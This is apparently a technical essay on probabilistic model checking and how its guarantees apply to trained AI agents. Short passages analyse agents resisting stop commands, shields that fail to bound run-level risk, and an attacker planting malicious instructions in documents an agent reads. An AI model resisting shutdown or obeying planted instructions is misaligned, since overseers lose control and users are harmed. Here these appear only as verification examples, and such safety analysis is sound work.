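# Probabilistic model checking as a language for AI safety guarantees

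## Models, policies and properties

Probabilistic model checking is a method for proving statements about systems that involve chance. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a precise statement about its behaviour, called the property. A computer program then works out whether the model satisfies the property, or the probability that it does. Engineers have used the method on wireless protocols, airbags, pacemakers and mobile robots. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of this work and describes a growing overlap with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and reward. This overlap raises the question of whether a property can still express a useful safety claim when the system's behaviour is learned rather than designed by people.

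The older, non-probabilistic form of model checking has the same three parts. The model lists the states a system can be in and the moves between them. The property might be that two processes never hold the same lock at once. The algorithm examines the whole model, whereas testing covers only some of its runs. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists three possible outcomes: the property holds, the model violates it, or the checker runs out of computing resources. If the checker has no bugs, the first two answers are certain to be right about the model. They apply to the real system only as far as the model describes it correctly.

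### Markov chains and the probability of a set of runs

The simplest probabilistic model is a Markov chain. It has a set of states, a starting state and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state, which add up to one. The next state depends only on the current one. The modeller labels states, with names such as "done" or "harm", so that properties can refer to them.

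Katoen's *The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape* illustrates the idea with Knuth and Yao's method for simulating a six-sided die with a fair coin. Three flips produce a face with probability 3/4. Otherwise the process returns to its state after the first flip and continues. Because of these loops, it isn't obvious that the die is fair. The probability of a given face is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of reaching it: 1/8 with no returns, 1/32 with one, 1/128 with two, and so on. This sum is 1/6 for every face, so the die is fair.

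That sum, like the rest of the field, depends on a definition of probability for sets of runs. A run is an infinite sequence of states (a system that has finished stays in its last state). A single run usually has probability zero, so we generally can't find the probability of a set by adding up the probabilities of its runs. The definition instead assigns a probability to the set of all runs that share a finite beginning, by multiplying the transition probabilities along that beginning. In a three-state chain from *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues), one such beginning has probability 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while the run that repeats the same cycle forever has probability zero. Probability theory extends these values to every set that can be built from these sets by complements and countable unions. This includes the set of all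 runs that ever reach harm and the sets that the logics below describe.

### Choices and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more available actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. The choice can represent a controller's decision, the unknown behaviour of the environment, the order in which parallel processes run, or a detail that the modeller left open.

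A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The literature also calls it a strategy, a scheduler or an adversary, depending on who makes the choices. A policy may depend only on the current state or also on the history of the run, and it may choose at random. An MDP alone does not determine the probability that a run reaches harm, because that probability depends on the choices made. Fixing a policy removes the choices and leaves a Markov chain.

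A small example makes this concrete. An agent in the state "work" has two actions. "Careful" leads to "done" with probability 0.5 and back to "work" with probability 0.5. "Fast" leads to "done" with probability 0.89, back to "work" with 0.10 and to "harm" with 0.01. Both "done" and "harm" are final. (Forejt and colleagues have a harsher example of the same shape, in which the risky procedure fails half the time.)

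Suppose the agent always chooses "fast", and let x be the probability that it ever reaches "harm" from "work". Either harm comes at once, with probability 0.01, or the agent finds itself back in "work" with probability 0.1 and faces the same x again. So

x = 0.01 + 0.1x,

which gives x = 0.01/0.9 = 1/90, or about 0.0111. That is a little more than the 0.01 risk of a single attempt, because some attempts lead to another. If the agent always chooses "careful", the probability of harm is 0. Other policies fall in between:

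| Policy | Probability of ever reaching "harm" | Probability of "done" within 3 steps | Average steps until the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "careful" | 0 | 0.875 | 2 |
| "Careful" or "fast" by a fair coin, each time | 0.0071 | 0.966 | 1.43 |
| "Fast" once, then always "careful" | 0.01 | 0.965 | 1.2 |
| Always "fast" | 0.0111 | 0.988 | 1.11 |

There are infinitely many policies, since an agent can remember and randomise in any way, but we don't need to check them all to find the minimum and maximum probability of reaching a set of states. Forejt and colleagues rely on a standard theorem that some policy without memory or randomisation achieves the minimum, and another such policy achieves the maximum. In the example, the only policies this simple are "always careful" and "always fast", so the minimum over all policies is 0 and the maximum is 1/90.

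For larger models, the checker solves one equation per state. For the maximum, a state's value is the largest of its actions' values, where an action's value is the probability-weighted average of the next states' values. Here the equation for "work" is x = max(0.5x, 0.01 + 0.1x), with solution 1/90. For the minimum, "min" replaces "max", and the solution is 0.

If the agent also has a third action, "wait", which leaves it in "work" with certainty, the equation for the maximum becomes x = max(x, 0.5x, 0.01 + 0.1x), and every number from 1/90 to 1 solves it. The correct maximum is the least solution, which is still 1/90 because waiting adds no danger.

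### Writing a property down

The standard notation for such questions is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL formula has an inner part about runs and an outer part about probability. In the inner part, F means "eventually", G means "always" and ¬ means "not". F harm is true of a run that reaches "harm" at some point, and G ¬harm is true of a run that never does. A property like G ¬harm, that a bad state never occurs, is called an invariant. Both F and G can carry a step bound, so F≤3 done is true of a run that reaches "done" within three steps.

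The outer part is the operator P with a bound. P≤0.02 [F harm] means that the probability of ever reaching harm is at most 0.02. In an MDP, the bound must hold under every policy, that is, for every way of resolving the choices. The notation leaves this condition implicit, but *Property Specification*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used checker PRISM, states it explicitly. An upper bound is therefore a claim about the maximum probability, and a lower bound is a claim about the minimum. Users can also ask for the maximum or minimum itself by writing Pmax=? or Pmin=? in place of a bound.

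| Formula | Reading | Answer for the agent in "work" |
|---|---|---|
| Pmax=? [F harm] | the highest probability of harm under any policy | 0.0111 |
| Pmin=? [F harm] | the lowest probability of harm under any policy | 0 |
| P≤0.02 [F harm] | under every policy, harm has probability at most 0.02 | true |
| P≤0.01 [F harm] | under every policy, harm has probability at most 0.01 | false, because of "always fast" |
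| P≥0.98 [G ¬harm] | under every policy, the agent avoids harm forever with probability at least 0.98 | true; the minimum is 0.9889 |
| P≥0.9 [F≤3 done] | under every policy, the agent finishes within 3 steps with probability at least 0.9 | false, because of "always careful" |

The implicit "every policy" in these formulas is easy to overlook. In the example, P≤0 [F harm] is false even though a perfectly safe policy exists, because the formula also covers the unsafe policies. To state that a safe policy exists, one can write that Pmin of harm is 0, or write ¬P>0 [F harm] ("it is not the case that every policy carries some risk"). Pmin of harm is the lowest probability of harm that a well-chosen policy could achieve. It doesn't limit the risk of the policy an agent actually follows, so a safety claim that needs the maximum would be worthless if it gave the minimum instead.

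A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the pattern of one whole run. Its operators can be nested, so G (request → F answer) is true of a run on which an answer eventually follows every request. PCTL does not allow an F directly inside a G, because each operator needs its own P. The inner formula therefore describes a state and the probabilities from there. For example, a PCTL formula can require that a broken-down system almost surely reaches a state from which it has a better than 0.99 chance of staying in operation for 100 time units. Checkers such as PRISM also accept an LTL formula inside a single P and compute the probability that a run fits the pattern. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) give the complexity of checking an MDP as doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula, but linear in formula length when the operators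 apply directly to labels. In both cases it is polynomial in the size of the model. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* that no algorithm can avoid the double exponential in general, though they also remarked that specifications tend to be short and programs large.

### From probability one to numbers

Model checking dates from 1981. According to Katoen, the first papers on probabilistic programs followed soon after and dealt with the yes-or-no question of whether a program satisfies its property with probability one. Randomised algorithms motivated this work. Identical processes on a network may toss coins to decide which goes first, and their designers wanted proof that the tossing would end.

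*Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) studies programs that run processes in parallel and make random choices. A scheduler decides which process moves next, and the program is correct only if it meets its specification with probability one under every scheduler. In MDP terms, each scheduler is a policy, so correctness is a claim about every policy. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis then showed how to compute the exact probability that a program without a scheduler meets its specification.

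Hansson and Jonsson published PCTL for Markov chains in 1994, and Bianco and de Alfaro extended it to MDPs a year later. With PCTL, a bound such as 0.02 could be part of the property itself. The checker PRISM appeared around 2002. A second checker, Storm, became open source in 2017 after five years of development, by Hensel and colleagues' count. Users once checked finished designs, but many now use a checker to compute a policy that meets the specification, above all in robotics.

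### Three kinds of guarantee, and a policy nobody wrote

Guarantees in probabilistic model checking differ in strength. A sure guarantee means that the property holds on every possible run. An almost-sure guarantee means that it holds with probability one, so runs that violate it may exist, but together they have probability zero. A quantitative guarantee means that the probability that the property holds is within a stated bound.

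All of them occur in the small example. Under the "always careful" policy, the agent surely avoids harm, since no run leads to it. The agent also almost surely finishes. A run could return to "work" forever, but the probability of returning n times in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Under any policy, the probability of harm is at most 1/90.

Anyone reading a hand-written controller can at least see which action its rule picks. The designers of a trained agent choose the reward and leave the rule to an optimisation process. Suppose they give the agent a penalty of 1 for every step and a penalty of c for reaching "harm". The average total penalty is 2 for "always careful" and (100 + c)/90 for "always fast", so the fast policy has the lower total whenever c is below 80. A designer who sets c to 50, which may look severe next to 1 per step, will get an agent that always chooses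 "fast" if the training succeeds. That policy's harm probability of 0.0111 does not appear in the reward and has to be computed separately.

A property can be checked over all policies. The result covers whatever policy training produces, including after retraining, provided the model still describes the system accurately. But the check assumes the agent might follow the worst available policy, which in many models is terrible. A system with a single disastrous action will fail every such check, however reliably the agent avoids that action.

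The alternative is to fix the trained policy and check the Markov chain that remains. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) do this for a policy that a checker computed, in a children's game where the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The policy with the best chance of winning wins with probability 0.631. They then compute the probability that this policy picks all the cherries in time, which it was not optimised for. That probability is 0.773, while a policy optimised for the cherries would reach 0.912. For a trained agent, the same step would check its actual behaviour, including behaviour that the reward did not mention. Unlike a check over all policies, this requires the policy to be in a form that the checker can process and to stay unchanged after the check. If the agent goes on learning, the result may no longer apply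 to the policy it follows.

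## Theorems: how sure, almost-sure and quantitative guarantees differ

For a given starting state and policy, the possible runs are the infinite sequences of states in which every step has positive probability. A property φ is a set of runs, and Pr(φ) is the probability that the agent's run belongs to it. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Piterman, 2018) defines sure, almost-sure and limit-sure guarantees. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) also defines the quantitative version, which includes a stated number.

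| Guarantee | Definition | Example for the agent in "work" |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | some policy has all its possible runs in φ | "always careful" never reaches "harm" |
| Almost-sure | some policy has Pr(φ) = 1 | "always careful" reaches "done" |
| Limit-sure | for every r below one, some policy has Pr(φ) ≥ r | reaching "done", since it even holds almost surely |
| Quantitative | some policy has Pr(φ) ≥ p, for a stated p | "always fast" reaches "done" with probability 89/90 |

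Each guarantee implies the ones below it if p is less than one. The definitions require only that a suitable policy exists. For a trained policy, one checks whether that policy meets the condition, and for a claim about all policies, every policy must meet it. For a single policy, the limit-sure guarantee is equivalent to the almost-sure one, because the policy satisfies φ with a fixed probability, and a probability that is at least r for every r below one must be one.

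No policy reaches "done" surely. A sure guarantee has to hold even on runs of probability zero, so the sizes of the model's nonzero probabilities don't matter. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024) point out in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* that one can analyse such a guarantee by replacing chance with an adversary that picks among the possible next states. Here the adversary returns the agent to "work" after every attempt, careful or fast, so the run never ends.

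In a finite MDP, almost-sure and limit-sure guarantees coincide for any single LTL property, because some policy attains the maximum probability. If there are policies that satisfy the property with probabilities 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, then some policy satisfies it with probability one. In an infinite MDP, the two guarantees can differ. Suppose an agent chooses a number n of inspections, with no upper limit, and harm then follows with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The agent can make the probability of avoiding harm arbitrarily close to one, but no choice of n makes it exactly one.

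### Invariants: sure and almost-sure coincide

For an invariant such as G ¬harm, there is no difference between sure and almost-sure if the model has discrete states. To prove this, fix any policy. If no possible run reaches "harm", the probability of reaching it is zero, so the sure guarantee implies the almost-sure one. For the converse, suppose some possible run does reach "harm". It gets there after a finite number of steps, say k, and the beginning of the run up to that point has probability

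p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each factor is the probability of one step. Every factor is positive because the run is possible, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. Every run that starts this way contains the harm. The probability of harm is therefore positive, and the almost-sure guarantee fails as well.

The policy may use memory and randomness, and the model may have infinitely many states, as long as the states are discrete. The proof only requires that any violation shows after finitely many steps, so it also covers properties with a deadline, such as F≤3 done.

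A positive probability can be tiny. If the only route to harm takes ten steps with probability 0.01 each, the route has probability 10⁻²⁰. No feasible amount of testing would find it, and a quantitative guarantee that harm is avoided with probability at least 0.999999999 would hold, but the sure guarantee is false.

The proof fails when states vary continuously. Suppose a robot's position after each step is drawn uniformly from the real numbers between 0 and 1, and the bad state is the exact position 0.5. The model allows a run that hits 0.5, but any exact position has probability zero, so the product above is also zero. The robot therefore avoids 0.5 almost surely, but not surely.

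A more practical problem arises when the bad region is an interval rather than a single point. Engineers often model motor noise with a normal distribution, which gives every interval positive probability. If such noise acts directly on the position, an invariant that excludes an interval cannot hold even almost surely, and the only possible guarantee is a quantitative bound on the probability of violating it. Discrete models have the same problem when every step is possible, as with language models that give every token positive probability.

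### "Eventually" and the missing deadline

Sure and almost-sure guarantees can differ for properties that require something good to happen eventually. No finite beginning of a run violates F done, because an agent that has spent a thousand steps in "work" may still finish. Under "always careful", only the run that stays in "work" forever violates F done, and that run has probability zero, so the policy satisfies the property almost surely but not surely. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) gives the example of a network that loses each message with probability p. A sender that repeats the message until it arrives succeeds almost surely, because the probability of k failures in a row is pᵏ.

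Ignoring a run of probability zero is harmless for most engineering purposes. An almost-sure "eventually" is weak because it sets no deadline. If a careful attempt succeeded with probability 0.000001 instead of 0.5, the agent would still finish with probability one, but it would take a million steps on average. With a deadline, the guarantee has to include a probability. In the original example, "always careful" misses a deadline of 20 steps with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so F≤20 done is very likely but neither sure nor almost sure.

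### Only the transition graph matters

In a finite model, whether an almost-sure guarantee is achievable depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. Doyen and Guha therefore specify their models by the possible transitions alone.

For reaching a target, take a policy without memory, which leaves a Markov chain with n states. Suppose that some path leads to "done" from every state the agent can reach. The shortest such path from each state has fewer than n steps and positive probability. Let ε be the smallest of these probabilities. The agent misses "done" in any block of n steps with probability at most 1 − ε, so it misses it through k blocks with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero. If instead the agent can reach a state from which no path leads to "done", it does so with positive probability, by the product argument above, and the guarantee fails.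 Both cases depend only on which paths exist. Changing the probabilities while keeping them positive can change ε, and so the speed of convergence, but not the limit.

In infinite models, whether an event has probability one can depend on the transition probabilities, not only on which transitions are possible. Suppose a counter starts at 1 and at each step goes up by one with probability u or down by one otherwise. For u = 0.5, it reaches zero with probability one. For u = 0.51, the same transitions are possible, but the probability of reaching zero is 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96.

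Since only the graph matters, a graph search can find all the states from which some policy reaches a target almost surely:

1. Mark the target states and every state from which some path leads to the target, using the actions that remain.
2. Delete the unmarked states.
3. Delete every action that might lead to a deleted state.
4. If anything changed, remove the marks and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

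Every surviving state has a path to the target, and no remaining action can take the agent outside the surviving set. A policy that always picks an action with some chance of moving one step closer to the target therefore reaches it almost surely. From a deleted state, either the target is unreachable or every path to it risks entering a state from which it is unreachable.

Adding an action "hurry" to the running example shows how deletions spread. It takes the agent from "work" to a new state "rush", where "fast" is the only action. The target is "done". In the first round "harm" stays unmarked, so the search deletes it, along with "fast" in both "work" and "rush". This leaves "rush" with no action, so the second round deletes "rush" and "hurry". The third round changes nothing, leaving "work", "done" and the action "careful". The search never used the number 0.5. Each round takes time proportional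 to the size of the graph, and every round but the last deletes at least one state, so the method runs in polynomial time.

To check a claim about every policy, we search for end components instead. Gaba defines an end component as a set of states in which the agent can stay with probability one and move from any state to any other. Every policy reaches the target almost surely if and only if the agent cannot enter an end component outside the target without first passing through the target. In the running example, "harm" forms an end component by itself. So does "work" if the agent has the action "wait", because it can then wait there forever.

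### Wrong numbers and missing transitions

Guarantees that depend only on the graph still hold when the probabilities are wrong, so they carry over between candidate environments that differ only in their probabilities. If a careful attempt really succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, "always careful" still avoids harm surely and finishes almost surely. Quantitative claims can fail when the probabilities are wrong. P≤0.02 [F harm] held in the example under every policy. But if a fast attempt really causes harm with probability 0.02 and finishes with probability 0.88, the maximum probability of harm rises to 0.02/0.9, or about 0.0222, and the claim is false.

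A missing transition, by contrast, can invalidate sure and almost-sure guarantees. Suppose the modeller left out a one-in-a-million chance that a careful attempt causes harm. Once that transition is included, no policy avoids harm surely or even almost surely, and none finishes almost surely. The quantitative result barely changes, since "always careful" now leads to harm with probability 0.000002.

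That number is small only because the task ends. Consider an agent that starts a new job whenever it finishes one, with a one-in-a-million risk of harm in each job. The probability that it gets through the first million jobs without harm is 0.37, and the probability that it avoids harm forever is zero. A modeller who left out the rare transition would compute a probability of one. For long-running agents, whether a rare transition exists can matter more than the exact value of any other number in the model.

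### One policy, two guarantees

A developer may want a mixed claim, such as that the system surely never causes harm and almost surely finishes the task. The same policy has to meet both parts, as "always careful" does in the running example.

This combination is easy to check in any finite MDP. For the invariant, sure and almost-sure are the same, so the whole claim is that, with probability one, the agent avoids harm and finishes. The checker first deletes "harm" and every action that risks it, then deletes any state left without an action, and repeats the process for each deleted state until nothing changes. It then runs the search for almost-sure reachability on what remains.

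The combination becomes harder when the sure part also requires something to happen eventually. Suppose the agent can be careful or choose a new action, "stop", which ends the run in the state "stopped" without finishing the task. The developer requires that every run ends (the sure part) and that the agent reaches "done" almost surely. The example is from Chatterjee and Piterman, with the names changed.

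| Policy | Does every possible run end? | Probability of "done" |
|---|---|---|
| Always "careful" | no, one run stays in "work" forever | 1 |
| "Careful" up to 10 times, then "stop" | yes | 0.9990 |
| "Careful" up to 20 times, then "stop" | yes | 0.999999 |

No policy meets both requirements. If every run must end, then on the run where every careful attempt fails, the policy has to choose "stop" after some finite number N of failures. N failures in a row have probability 2⁻ᴺ, so the probability of "done" is below one, though the developer can bring it as close to one as they like by increasing N. The sure guarantee can therefore be combined with a limit-sure guarantee but not with an almost-sure one, even though limit-sure and almost-sure coincide for a single property.

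The gap between probability one and 0.999999 rarely matters in practice, but choosing N, the number of attempts, depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If each succeeds with probability 0.5, ten attempts are enough to finish the task with probability 0.999. If the true probability is 0.01, ten attempts finish it with probability 0.096, and reaching 0.999 takes 688. The graph still shows that good policies exist, but the developer's ten-attempt policy is no longer one of them.

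Berthon and colleagues combine a sure requirement with quantitative ones. In their example, a game-show contestant can roll a red die, which has three faces that win a bike and three that mean "roll again", or a green die, which ends the game with a surfboard. Because the show is live, the contestant must fix a maximum number of red rolls in advance. The contestant can then win the bike with any probability below one, but not with probability one. Berthon and colleagues prove more generally that once the checker has removed the states from which the sure requirement is unachievable, the requirement does not rule out any combination of probabilities strictly inside the achievable range. The hard part is deciding which combinations on the edge of that range a policy can attain.

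Some claims that combine sure and almost-sure guarantees are achievable only with unlimited memory. Doyen and Guha describe a small example, which one can picture as a server that must complete backups again and again on every run. An automatic attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. A manual override always works, but the server should almost surely use it only finitely often. One solution is to allow up to n automatic attempts in round n and use the override only if they all fail, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. These probabilities add up to one, so the expected number of overrides is one, and with probability one there are only finitely many. Every run still completes a backup in every round.

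The counter in this policy grows without limit. A policy with finite memory must use the override after some fixed maximum number of failures, because otherwise one of its possible runs would go without backups forever. The chance of an override in each round therefore stays above a fixed positive number, so with probability one the server uses the override infinitely often. Any real controller has finite memory and so cannot achieve the theoretical guarantee for this claim, though it can make overrides as rare as its memory allows.

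### The cost of checking

Most complexity results in this area concern parity conditions, which give every state a whole number called its priority. In Chatterjee and Piterman's version, a run satisfies the condition if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For instance, giving "done" and "stopped" priority 0 and "work" priority 1 expresses that the run ends. Any LTL property can be written as a parity condition by adding states to the model that track the run's progress.

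To check whether some policy surely satisfies a parity condition, one replaces chance with an adversary and solves the resulting two-player parity game. This problem is in NP ∩ coNP, where both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. Since 2017 researchers have had quasipolynomial algorithms for it, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm for decades, and Doyen and Guha still described the problem as open in January 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model as of October 7, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff and stochastic games as well. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that a polynomial-time algorithm followed in November for stochastic games in which two opponents see the whole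 state. Parity games translate into such games in polynomial time, so they now have a polynomial-time algorithm too.

In the other common kind of condition in these results, each transition earns a payoff and the agent should keep the average high. A good long-run average still allows arbitrarily long bad stretches. A window condition is stricter. It requires that, from some point on, the average counted from any step reaches a threshold within a fixed number ℓ of steps. In a weaker, "bounded" version, each run may have its own ℓ. Gaba studies policies that guarantee a low threshold surely and a higher one almost surely or limit-surely. As with "stop", the almost-sure and limit-sure cases can differ. In one three-state example, the agent can surely keep the average at 1 while limit-surely reaching 5, but it cannot combine the sure guarantee with an almost-sure 5. If the window condition has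 to hold from the first step, a violation shows on a finite run, so sure and almost-sure guarantees coincide, as they do for invariants.

| Question: does some policy achieve this? | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm surely and reach a target almost surely, in an MDP | polynomial | the graph search above |
| One parity condition surely, in an MDP | polynomial, through parity games | Kalai |
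| One parity condition surely and another almost surely, in an MDP, with finite memory | polynomial, through parity games | Chatterjee and Piterman |
| The same with unlimited memory | NP ∩ coNP | Chatterjee and Piterman |
| The same in an MDP with an added adversary | coNP-complete | Chatterjee and Piterman |
| The same with an adversary and a fixed number of priorities in both conditions | polynomial | Doyen and Guha |
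| One parity condition surely, and several final states each with at least a stated probability, in an MDP | at most exponential | Berthon and colleagues |
| Two window thresholds with fixed ℓ, in an MDP | polynomial in the model and ℓ | Gaba |
| Two window thresholds, bounded version, in an MDP | NP ∩ coNP | Gaba |

A policy can need a lot of memory even when the check is fast. For window conditions with fixed ℓ, Gaba shows that a policy combining sure and almost-sure guarantees needs memory at most proportional to the number of states times ℓ. For sure and limit-sure guarantees, the memory can grow in proportion to 1/qⁿ, where q is the smallest probability in the model and n is the number of states. With ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, 1/qⁿ is ten billion. The memory can grow this much because the policy has to count its attempts, and in the worst case success depends on a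 long chain of unlikely steps.

The added adversary matters for agents that deal with people or other programs, whose behaviour may not follow fixed probabilities. With this adversary, the mixed problem is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove P = NP. But the difficulty comes from the number of priorities, and many practical requirements need only two or three. For these, Doyen and Guha's algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and also constructs the policy.

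## Writing safety claims as formulas, and what the formulas leave out

Before a checker can check a safety claim, someone has to translate it into a formula. This is easy to get wrong, because formulas that look alike can have very different meanings. The table gives seven claims a developer might make about an agent. The notation follows PRISM and Storm, though neither checker accepts all seven in exactly this form.

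| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent never reaches a bad state | A [G ¬harm] |
| It causes harm within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.001 | P≤0.001 [F≤1000 harm] |
| From every reachable state, a stop command works within k steps with probability at least 0.99 | P≥1 [G (stop → P≥0.99 [F≤k stopped])] |
| It never accesses data without prior authentication | P≥1 [¬access W authenticated] |
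| The expected damage is at most 5 | R≤5 [C] |
| If a sensor fails before any harm, harm follows with probability at most 0.05 | P=? [¬harm U (failure ∧ F harm)] / P=? [¬harm U failure] ≤ 0.05 |
| The agent can keep the risk of harm to 0.01, whatever an attacker does | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ P≤0.01 [F harm] |

### What each formula means

A means "on every run", so A [G ¬harm] guarantees that no run reaches a harmful state. In a model with discrete states, P≥1 [G ¬harm] is equivalent. If A [G ¬harm] is false, PRISM outputs a path to a harmful state, which helps the developer find the fault.

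In the claim about 1,000 steps, a step is whatever the modeller chose, such as a token, a tool call or a second of driving. The formula places no limit on what happens after step 1,000. With one-second steps it covers less than 17 minutes, and an agent that only just meets the bound in every 1,000-step period has about an 8% chance of causing harm within a day.

The stop formula has one probability inside another. The inner part requires that, if a state has a stop command, the agent stops within k steps with probability at least 0.99. The outer part requires this of every state the agent can reach. Moving the 0.99 to the outer part gives P≥0.99 [G (stop → F≤k stopped)], which requires that, with probability at least 0.99, every stop command in the whole run works. An agent that obeys each command independently with probability 0.99 satisfies the nested formula. But it obeys 100 commands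 in a row with probability only 0.37, so it can fail the second formula. Both formulas are lower bounds and must hold even under the policy that resists stopping the most. Neither requires the agent to stay stopped unless the developer replaces "stopped" with P≥1 [G stopped].

PRISM users can also write filter(forall, …) to check a formula in every reachable state. Older versions did this by default, but current ones check only the initial state. Without the filter, stop → P≥0.99 [F≤k stopped] is true of any model that starts without a stop command, whatever happens later.

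The authentication claim, ¬access W authenticated, uses W, or "weak until". It is true of any run in which the agent does not access the data before authenticating, including a run in which it does neither. The ordinary "until", U, would also require the agent to authenticate eventually, so an agent that never authenticated would violate it even if it never accessed the data. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses this ordering rule as an example of a constraint that a fluent plan can violate. The formula still allows the agent to access data after logging out, because one authentication satisfies it for the rest of the run. An invariant such as G ¬(access ∧ ¬logged_in) would require a valid login at every access.

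R bounds an expected total instead of a probability. The modeller attaches numbers, called rewards even when they measure damage, to states or actions, and C adds them up over the whole run. If harm in the running example causes damage of 50, "always fast" has an expected damage of 50/90, or about 0.56.

Writing F done in place of C counts damage only until the agent reaches "done", so the result depends on how the logic treats runs that never get there. Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, define three conventions, which count the damage of such a run as zero, as infinity (as PRISM does), or as whatever it accumulated. In the example, the harmful runs are exactly the ones that miss "done", so the expected damage of "always fast" is 0, infinite or 0.56, respectively.

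Storm's documentation page *Properties* gives the formula P=? [F a || F b] for conditional claims. This is the probability that a run reaches a, given that it also reaches b, in either order. Suppose a sensor fails before any harm in 10% of runs, and harm follows in 5% of these. In another 2% of runs, a harmful crash comes first and breaks the sensor. With a as harm and b as sensor failure, Storm's formula gives (0.005 + 0.02)/0.12, or about 0.21, but the risk of harm after an earlier failure is 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. The ratio in the table gives 0.05 because it counts only runs in which the failure comes before any harm. This ratio applies to a Markov chain. In an MDP, the policy that maximises the numerator might differ from the one that minimises the denominator.

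The claim about an attacker is written in rPATL, a logic for games in which each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. The formula means the agent has a policy that keeps the probability of harm at or below 0.01, whatever policies the other players follow. In a three-player example from Chen and colleagues, players 1 and 3 can together reach a target with probability at least 0.5, but players 1 and 2 cannot because player 3 can block the way forever. If an rPATL safety claim is false, the opponents have a joint policy, in effect an attack, that pushes the risk above the bound however the agent acts.

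The players in these games see the whole state, which can make the result too optimistic. Suppose an attacker hides malicious instructions in some documents, and the state includes which documents those are. The agent's safe policy may then be to open only the clean documents, but a real agent may be unable to tell which ones are clean.

### Which policies a bound covers

Suppose a developer wants the probability of harm in the running example to be at most 0.005. The developer can check this in three ways.

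| Check | Result | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pmax of harm ≤ 0.005 | false (0.0111) | every policy the model allows |
| Pmin of harm ≤ 0.005 | true (0) | at least one policy, perhaps not the agent's |
| Harm ≤ 0.005 in the Markov chain of the trained policy | true for "always careful" (0), false for the coin-flipping policy (0.0071) | the trained policy only |

On its own, P≤0.005 [F harm] is a claim about every policy. Inside PRISM's operator multi(…), which combines several requirements, it is a condition that only some policy has to meet, together with the others. In the example, multi(P≤0.005 [F harm], P≥0.97 [F≤3 done]) is true, which means only that a developer could build an agent that meets both requirements. The "always careful" policy does not, because it finishes within three steps with probability only 0.875. An agent that is careful twice and then uses "fast" once finishes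 in that time with probability 0.9725, at a 0.0025 risk of harm.

Pmin also appears in the design of shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then follows the safest policy. The shield allows every action whose risk is within a chosen threshold, but the probability of harm over a whole run can still exceed that threshold. In the running example, "fast" has a risk of 0.01 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.01, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows it. The shield allows it again after every return to "work", so an agent that always chooses "fast" causes harm with probability 0.0111, above the threshold.

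In a game, rPATL has the same weakness as Pmin on the agent's side, since it only requires that a safe policy exists for the agent. To test a trained agent against attackers, one can fix its policy and leave the attackers' choices open. If the attackers act together, the result is an MDP in which Pmax of harm is the risk under the worst attack.

### From one task to a million

A small risk per task adds up when an agent performs many tasks. If each task has probability p of harm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harm in n tasks is

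1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For "always fast", p is 1/90, and over 100 tasks the probability is 1 − (89/90)¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. Keeping it below 1% over a million tasks requires p to be at most about 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. For small risks, the probability is close to n × p, which here is 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01.

Without independence, n × p is still an upper limit on the probability of any harm, but harms may cluster. Suppose a million copies of an agent share a flaw, and with probability 10⁻⁸ some event triggers it in all of them at once. The probability of harm is then 10⁻⁸ for each copy and also for the whole group, but if one copy causes harm, they all do. A per-task bound is the same whether the copies fail together like this or independently.

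Safety standards in other industries have targets of a similar size. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the guidelines of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. The table's figures for these levels come from the software company itemis.

| Standard | Category | Permitted probability of failure |
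|---|---|---|
| FAA | major (possible injuries) | about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
| FAA | hazardous (a few serious or fatal injuries) | about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| FAA | catastrophic (multiple deaths) | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| IEC 61508, frequent or continuous use | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| IEC 61508, frequent or continuous use | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
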